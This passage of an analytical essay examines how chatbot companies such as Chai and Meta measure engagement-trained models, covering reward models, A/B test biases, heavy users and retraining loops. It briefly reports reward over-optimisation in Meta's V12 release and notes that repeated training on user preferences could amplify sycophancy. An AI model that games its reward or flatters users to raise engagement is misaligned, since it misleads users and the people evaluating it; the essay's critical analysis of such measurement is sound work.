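Chai's labels came from unbalanced logs, but they could still improve the choice of replies. Any part of the score that depended only on the context was the same for all four candidates, so it didn't affect which one was chosen.

Further tests suggest that what remained was more than noise. A reward model that had learned only to recognise loyal users would choose among the candidates at random, however much data it was trained on. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million rows, and the gain in conversation length rose by about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. Choosing from eight candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%. The reward model also worked with Pygmalion, a chatbot that someone else had fine-tuned from the same base model.

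These results show that the reward model's choices were better than chance on average, but not that everything it favours raises return. For example, a reward model might favour replies that stay in character, which raise return by 3 percentage points, and replies that ask about the user's day, which add 2. It might also favour pet names, because devoted users often receive them, and these might lower return by 2 points. If the effects add up, a test would show a gain of 3 points, and the company might release the model without noticing that it would do better without the pet names.

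Finding such a fault requires another arm in the experiment, with a reward model that ignores pet names. Another useful arm would choose replies by a simple rule, such as always picking the longest candidate or the one that asks a question. Chai's thirty-day test had neither arm, so a crude preference for some style could account for part of the gain.

A live test also measures all the effects of a change, including changes in what users do. *When Both Sides Adapt* shows how this can mislead, using an example about email. An old model and a new one both write usable drafts of routine emails 90% of the time. The new model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages users to bring it difficult emails. It writes usable drafts for 70% of those, compared with 30% for the old model. But because it receives so many more difficult emails, its success rate over two turns is 81%, compared with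 87% for the old model. An A/B test that counted usable drafts would therefore favour the old model, even though it is no better at routine emails and worse at difficult ones.

Retention is less vulnerable to this problem because it counts people rather than drafts. If better replies lead users to bring harder requests and therefore return more often, the extra visits are part of the effect the company wants to measure. However, a whole system's effect on retention over thirty days is not the response effect of any single reply.

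### Meta's tests with hearts

Han and colleagues tested their heart predictor by randomly assigning users of Meta's general assistant to a baseline or to one of two versions trained with the predictor. Hearts per message rose by 9.7% with a low weight on the predictor and by 28% with a higher weight. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart predictor's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Using the same prompts for every version removes differences between users and requests. A predictor trained on unbalanced logs can therefore still forecast which version will receive more hearts.

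The 9.7% gain is less certain than it appears, because the team assigned users at random but calculated the margins as if each of the million prompts in a group were independent. One enthusiastic user can give dozens of hearts, which makes the true uncertainty larger. With about 1,000 hearts in the baseline group and 1,097 in the other, a 17% increase in the variance would make the result statistically insignificant. The 28% gain would remain significant even if the variance were eight times as large.

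Because the rate is per message, it also gives more weight to heavy users. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, three uses where hearts were already common. Han and colleagues did not report whether the new versions led more people to return.

### Meta's character releases

Nie and colleagues tested each new version of Meta's character chatbot against the one it was to replace, usually with 10% of traffic in each group for seven days. Of the two engagement measures described earlier, breadth is how often users were active and depth is how much the active users did. The win rates are how often the model of annotators' preferences rated the new version's reply above the old one's, on prompts from ordinary users and from Meta's internal testing.

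| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| V8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.5) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.6) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.1% (±0.5) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
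| V14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±4.0) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The paper reports that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but its results table shows only six that did. V8 had slightly lower breadth, and V12 had lower depth. Five of the eight changes in breadth were clearly positive, as were five of the eight in depth.

This is good evidence that Meta's process as a whole made people use the characters more. It is weak evidence about the effect of engagement labels, because most of the reward came from annotators' preferences and each release changed many things at once. For example, V9 introduced pictures on request. In a separate test, these raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, which is as large as V9's whole gain. Nie and colleagues report no test that removed only the user signal models, whereas Chai's versions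 differed only in the reward model.

### What went wrong with V12

V12 had the highest win rate on user prompts, but its users were no more active than before and its depth fell. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had led the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model could not score reliably.

The paper never lists the parts of V12's reward, so it is unclear which signals V12 was trained on. Nie and colleagues cite the "failure of the V12 experiment" as a reason for keeping the user signal models out of reinforcement learning, which suggests that V12 had used them directly. But when they describe the failure itself, they blame overfitting to user traffic and do not mention those models. In their general description of the method, preference scores guided reinforcement learning. V12's reward may have combined these scores with the user signal models.

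The 70.7% came from the model of annotators' preferences, so a reward can be misleading even when it is not based on engagement labels. V12 was therefore clearly over-optimised, but it is weak evidence that engagement labels were the cause.

After V12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%. The paper says later versions did so, but V14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 had also succeeded at 66.5%. The gap between win rates on user prompts and internal prompts looks like a better warning sign. V12's win rate was 27 points higher on user prompts, while V14's was 11 points higher. With only one failure among eight releases, it is hard to set a threshold for either measure.

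### Whose behaviour an average reflects

The measure used in a test determines whose behaviour counts most. Chai excludes conversations of over 100 messages when it calculates average length, which can make an improvement look like a failure. Retention does not have this problem. For example, if three conversations last 10, 10 and 90 messages, their average is 37. If a better chatbot extends them to 12, 12 and 150, the longest is excluded and the average falls to 12.

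Meta's depth measure counts long use but includes only users who were active during the test. Suppose each version of the chatbot is tested on 1,000 users. On the old version, 100 heavy users send 100 messages each, 400 light users send 5 each, and the rest send none. The average among active users is 24 messages. If the new version drives away half the light users, the average rises to 37, even though the total number of messages falls by 8%.

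Breadth would fall in this example, so the two measures are more informative together. Even together, though, they don't show which users wrote more. V13 raised depth by 19.4% and breadth by only 2.1%, which could mean that most users wrote somewhat more or that the heaviest users wrote much more. Meta did not publish separate results for heavy and light users.

Short tests also miss many infrequent users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a site with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, two-thirds of whom are daily visitors. A week-long test would reach nearly all of them, but only about 21% of people who visit one day in thirty on average. The paper shows that doubling the length of a test typically only halves the bias. Chai's retention test avoided this problem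 because it followed a fixed group of new users from the start.

Even when a test includes light users, an overall gain can hide a loss among them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking system at Pinterest, a site where people browse and save pictures. The system penalised pictures that people opened and closed within a second. Overall engagement on the home page improved, but longer measurement showed declining retention among less active users. Among the most active users, looks shorter than a second rarely led to anything, but for the others that threshold was closer to half a second. The one-second rule had therefore treated some useful glances by less active users as signs of dislike. When the team used a separate cut-off for each group, the trends became positive for both.

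### Old habits and new characters

Long-term users of companion apps may react badly to a new model for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Before mid-2024, MiniMax judged models mainly by A/B tests that measured how long people kept using the product, how much time they spent on it and how many turns they took. Many users had long histories with particular characters. When the company changed the model, even to one it considered better, the characters' voices changed. Some users complained on social media or switched back to the old model.

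This inertia makes a new model look worse at first, though novelty can have the opposite effect. Inertia also complicates the analysis, because people who switch back to the old model still belong to the group assigned to the new one. Dropping them would introduce selection bias, since the people left would mostly be those who liked the change. Keeping them measures the effect of offering the new model. If many people switch back, that effect is smaller than the effect of using it.

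MiniMax responded by building a system that could run tests on characters the user had not met before, so that users had no shared history to make a change of voice feel like a betrayal. But these tests cover only the beginning of a relationship, and people who often try new characters may differ from those who have talked to one character for a year. A model could be better for newcomers and worse for established users, so a company needs results for both groups to decide whom to move to it. Chai's thirty-day test has a similar limit because it included only new users.

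Users' habits can also hide improvements. *When Both Sides Adapt* points out that people stop asking a chatbot for things they have learned it does badly. If a new model is better at one of those things, a short test may find no difference because nobody asks for it. New users have not learned to avoid the task, but they may not think to try it either.

### Training on the latest traffic

Most of these tests compare versions after one round of training, but companies train repeatedly. If a version suits heavy users, more of them stay and supply logs for training the next version, which may then suit them even better. Over several rounds, heavy users could account for a growing share of the data.

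Heavy users accumulate because they are more likely to return, even before any such loop begins. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a service in a steady state, in which as many users of each type arrive as leave. The number of users of each type then equals arrivals divided by the rate of leaving. In the earlier row-counting example, 90% of heavy users and 30% of light users return each month. If 10 heavy and 90 light users arrive each month, the app will settle at 100 heavy users and about 129 light ones. Heavy users are then 10% of arrivals but 44% of the people using the app.

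If a new version raises heavy users' return rate to 92% and changes nothing for light users, heavy users will eventually number 125, or 49% of the total. Their share of rows hardly changes, because they already supply 98% of them, sending 300 messages each against 5 for each light user. The loop can therefore change the data more when each user has equal weight than when each row does. When each row has equal weight, the larger risk may be that the mix of heavy users shifts towards whichever group the latest version suits best.

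The loop can also run in the opposite direction if a new version mainly helps less active users. Pinterest's reward for deeper sessions increased the number of successful sessions by 0.48% among less active users and by 0.24% among the most active.

Nie and colleagues tested the value of recent traffic over a single round. They trained the same starting model on prompts from either the latest version's traffic or earlier versions' traffic. The model trained on recent prompts achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. If recent traffic over-represented very active users, we would expect a larger gain in depth than in breadth. But recent conversations also more closely match what the chatbot now has to answer. The team favours this second explanation, though the test cannot distinguish it from the first.

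Theory does not establish whether repeated training would amplify the imbalance. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, retraining converges on factors in the outcome that do not depend on the model, even when the model's own influence is stronger. This makes runaway feedback less of a concern, but a user's baseline return rate is one of these factors, so retraining could be stable and still rely on who the users are.

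*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found in experiments that traits rarely grew stronger over successive rounds of one form of fine-tuning. But according to the paper, amplification is still plausible when companies repeatedly train on users' preferences, since users may consistently favour traits such as warmth or sycophancy.

Pinterest directly observed a training loop that affected which items, rather than which users, appeared in its data. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that after the company deployed a ranking model, new training data covered only pictures that the model had ranked highly. Models trained on the latest data could not beat the one already in use. The team then set aside a small share of traffic for randomly chosen pictures, and models trained on this smaller dataset performed better. Randomising a chatbot's replies could help in the same way,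 but heavy users would still supply most of the training examples.

No chatbot company appears to have published how heavy users' share of its labels changed between training rounds, though each could calculate this from its own logs. A rising share would not prove that training was the cause, because advertising or new features can also attract more enthusiasts. To isolate the effect of training, a company could randomly divide its users into two groups and retrain a separate chatbot on each group's logs for several rounds, giving every row equal weight for one chatbot and every user equal weight for the other.
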